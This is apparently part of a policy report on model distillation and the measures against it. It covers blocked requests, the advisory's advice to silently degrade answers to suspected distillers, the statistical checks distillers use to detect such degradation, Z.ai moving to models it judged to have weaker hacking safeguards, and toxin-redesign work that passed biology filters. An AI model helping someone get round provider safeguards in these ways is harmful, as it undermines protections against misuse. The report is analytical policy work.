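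| Requests from distillers | Blocked correctly | Blocked by mistake | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.85 million | 97,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 28,500 | 99,970 | 78% |

Honest customers have about the same number of requests blocked in both cases. But in the second case, a blocked request is weak evidence against the sender, so a company that punishes people for blocked requests would mostly punish innocent ones.

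Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests even when the customer receives no answer, to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive. Clubic reports that several developers also had to change their software to fit the new rules on conversations and reasoning. Anthropic loses revenue too, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

### Silent changes for suspected distillers

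A blocked distiller knows it needs a new account, so the agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make them waste time and money on poor data. Help Net Security reports that, under this advice, a provider can shorten the reasoning, vary the style, reach the correct answer by a different path, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the customer. For confirmed distillers, it can alter the answers more freely.

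The measures that least harm honest customers probably also hinder distillers least. In Jiang's experiments, rewording the answers hardly affected a capable student model. Answering with a weaker model is more promising, since weaker teachers have tended to produce weaker students.

According to CyberInsider, the advisory mentions quality-control systems that distillers use to detect when a provider has degraded or altered its responses. This is easy when the questions have known answers. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of a set of questions right and the provider lowers this to 80%. On 400 questions, the distiller expects 360 correct answers but gets about 320. The standard deviation from chance is only √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6, so chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of 40. The distiller can then discard the data and use another account. Smaller changes would be harder to notice but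 would also do less damage to the student model.

Someone flagged by mistake is worse off, because most customers don't test the service they pay for. A programmer might spend days on faults that a weaker model introduced, and can't appeal a decision they haven't been told about. Researchers are especially likely to be flagged, since they often run thousands of similar questions through a new account. If the provider secretly gives them a weaker model, they may publish results that understate what the model they meant to test can do, including how dangerous it is.

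The agencies recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. A provider can tell a government institute it already works with, but not an independent researcher whose purpose it doesn't know. Anthropic's September account of its measures describes blocked requests, bans and identity checks, which the customer can at least notice.

### Claude Fable 5 and hacking requests

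A company can also stop its model from helping nearly all users with a dangerous subject, whether or not they seem to be distilling. The best-documented test of this outside a laboratory is Z.ai's attempt to collect hacking solutions before it released GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Z.ai abandoned Claude Fable 5 because of that model's safeguards.

Z.ai's employees kept seeking data on hacking, switching to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that American government evaluators later rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, able to build complete exploits.

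The refusals therefore protected Fable 5's outputs but did not prevent a strong open release. GLM-5.3 might have been better if Z.ai had obtained Fable 5's solutions, but Anthropic gives no estimate of the difference. The minimum-cost argument about open models also applies to teachers, since a distiller can use whichever adequate teacher is easiest to query. One company's refusals delay the distiller only if every comparable teacher also refuses.

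Refusing requests on a subject such as exploit writing is still more practical than protecting every output from distillation. Most customers never ask a model to write exploits, so a refusal doesn't affect them, whereas altering the reasoning in outputs affects anyone who wants a proof or a working program. The company can also judge a request by its content, without identifying the sender. A refusal gives the student model no solution to copy, and the company can verify the few professionals who need help with the subject and give them separate access.

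Anthropic's report describes a biology case in which filters on its stronger models seem to have worked. A researcher outside the United States used a disguised connection to get help with work on dangerous bird flu viruses. Because the filters blocked such work, the researcher's exchanges were all with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. The researcher was not distilling, but the same filters would have applied to a distiller.

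In two other cases, however, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, and Anthropic's filters let most of the work through because similar research can produce painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in this kind of research, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

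Refusals also do not stop a student model from learning harmful skills indirectly. Anthropic's research suggests that a student may become better at hacking by learning ordinary programming from its teacher. To prevent this, a company would have to withhold much of what customers pay for or restrict access to the whole model, which is the strictest access control and loses the most customers. Anthropic has not made Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 available to the general public, and it reports no distillation attempts against either.

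### Conversations bought from real customers

Access controls work least well when the distiller never contacts the provider. Anthropic says the transcripts SenseTime bought came from data vendors, which had collected them through intermediaries such as third-party apps. Many of the users probably didn't know their conversations were being saved.

Banning a reseller like the one MiniMax set up can stop new conversations but can't retrieve the old ones, and its customers may move to another reseller. A provider could require apps built on its model to keep no logs, but many apps need logs to work properly, and the provider can't inspect every app's servers.

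A distiller that buys conversations can't choose the questions, so it may have to buy a great deal of irrelevant material to find examples of one specialised skill. The transcripts also reflect the protections the provider applied at the time, so they would normally contain summaries instead of full reasoning traces, and refusals where the customer asked about a forbidden subject. Protecting outputs and refusing certain subjects are therefore more useful against this route than banning accounts.

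### What the law covers

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* points out, and the agencies accept in their advisory that it is a legitimate technique. The companies' most direct protection is contract law, since their terms of use restrict customers' use of outputs to train competing models. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. A developer that buys transcripts may never have accepted the terms, and the reseller that did may have used a false name.

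It is legally unsettled whether anyone owns a model's outputs. American copyright law requires a human author, so text that a model generates without much human contribution may have no copyright to infringe. A company might have a stronger claim that its reasoning traces are trade secrets, because it takes steps to hide them. That claim would be harder to make about final answers, which the company sells to millions of people.

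In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) treated distillation as one of several threats to American intellectual property in AI. She said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use it to extract capabilities from American models. A court would still have to decide whether those capabilities were anyone's property.

American developers also have reason to be careful about how they argue against distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. A developer that defends its right to train on other people's work may struggle to explain why others should not train on its model's outputs.

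Using stolen cards or login credentials is fraud, whatever the user does with the answers. That gives the authorities a case against the thief, often a proxy service, but they would still need to show that the developer was responsible.

### Government measures so far

American policy has mostly been warnings and offers of help. In the April 2026 memo, Kratsios promised to share information about distillation with companies, help them coordinate, and help develop best practices, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. A Lawfare commentary welcomed the speed of the response but called the promised actions underwhelming.

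The memo's concern about safeguards also went beyond misuse. Axios reports that Kratsios warned of distillers removing protections meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A measure designed for that purpose would not necessarily make a student model less useful for hacking or biological weapons.

The State Department's cable asked American diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, according to TechRadar. Foreign cooperation could matter because proxy networks can place their accounts in third countries, as Moonshot's apparently did in Singapore and Japan. The September advisory then gave companies non-binding technical recommendations.

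Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026. Sanctions could deter a developer that sells abroad or depends on foreign suppliers and investors, but they could not recall weights it had already published. The government would also have to decide how much evidence is enough to punish a company, and the advisory's errors about dates and model names suggest that this needs more care than it has had so far.

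Anthropic also presents distillation as a reason to restrict chip exports, since developers need chips to train on the answers they collect. Fewer chips would probably slow Chinese developers in general. But the former Alibaba engineer who spoke to Reuters said a shortage of computing power was a reason to distil. Tighter restrictions could therefore make American models' answers more valuable to Chinese developers.

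### Whether any measure has lengthened the lag

The companies report figures on banned accounts, blocked requests and extracted reasoning, but not on how long an open developer takes to match a closed model. If distillers collect less from one company, they may simply have moved to another, as Z.ai did. To rule this out, the American companies would have to combine their estimates for each distiller across all their models.

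It is also too early to see an effect in new releases. The stricter protections date from around September and October 2026, while the estimated lags of about four to eight months are based on models released before then. Developers can also keep training on data they collected earlier.

Once enough new models are available, researchers could compare developers that relied heavily on closed teachers with those that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group's average lag on a hacking test rises from five months to eight, while the second group's rises from six to seven. The second group's extra month probably reflects something else, such as a shortage of chips or faster progress at the frontier, so the estimated effect of the protections would be two months. But with only a handful of large open releases a year, one unusual model could change the result. The estimate would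 also be too low if the second group had learned from the first group's open models.

Outside developers could query Anthropic's Opus models but not, as far as Anthropic knows, its restricted model Mythos Preview. If open models take much longer to match Mythos Preview on a task than they took to match Opus, the lack of access may be part of the reason. The task may also be harder to learn, so the comparison would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared for several restricted models.

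Training experiments could separate these causes more cleanly. OpenAI has run an internal study that starts every training run from the same pretrained student. Some students learn only from what customers can normally see, while others also receive the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The study compares them to measure how much additional hacking ability the traces transfer. To estimate the effect on the lag, researchers would also need to train a student without teacher outputs and continue every run with reinforcement learning.
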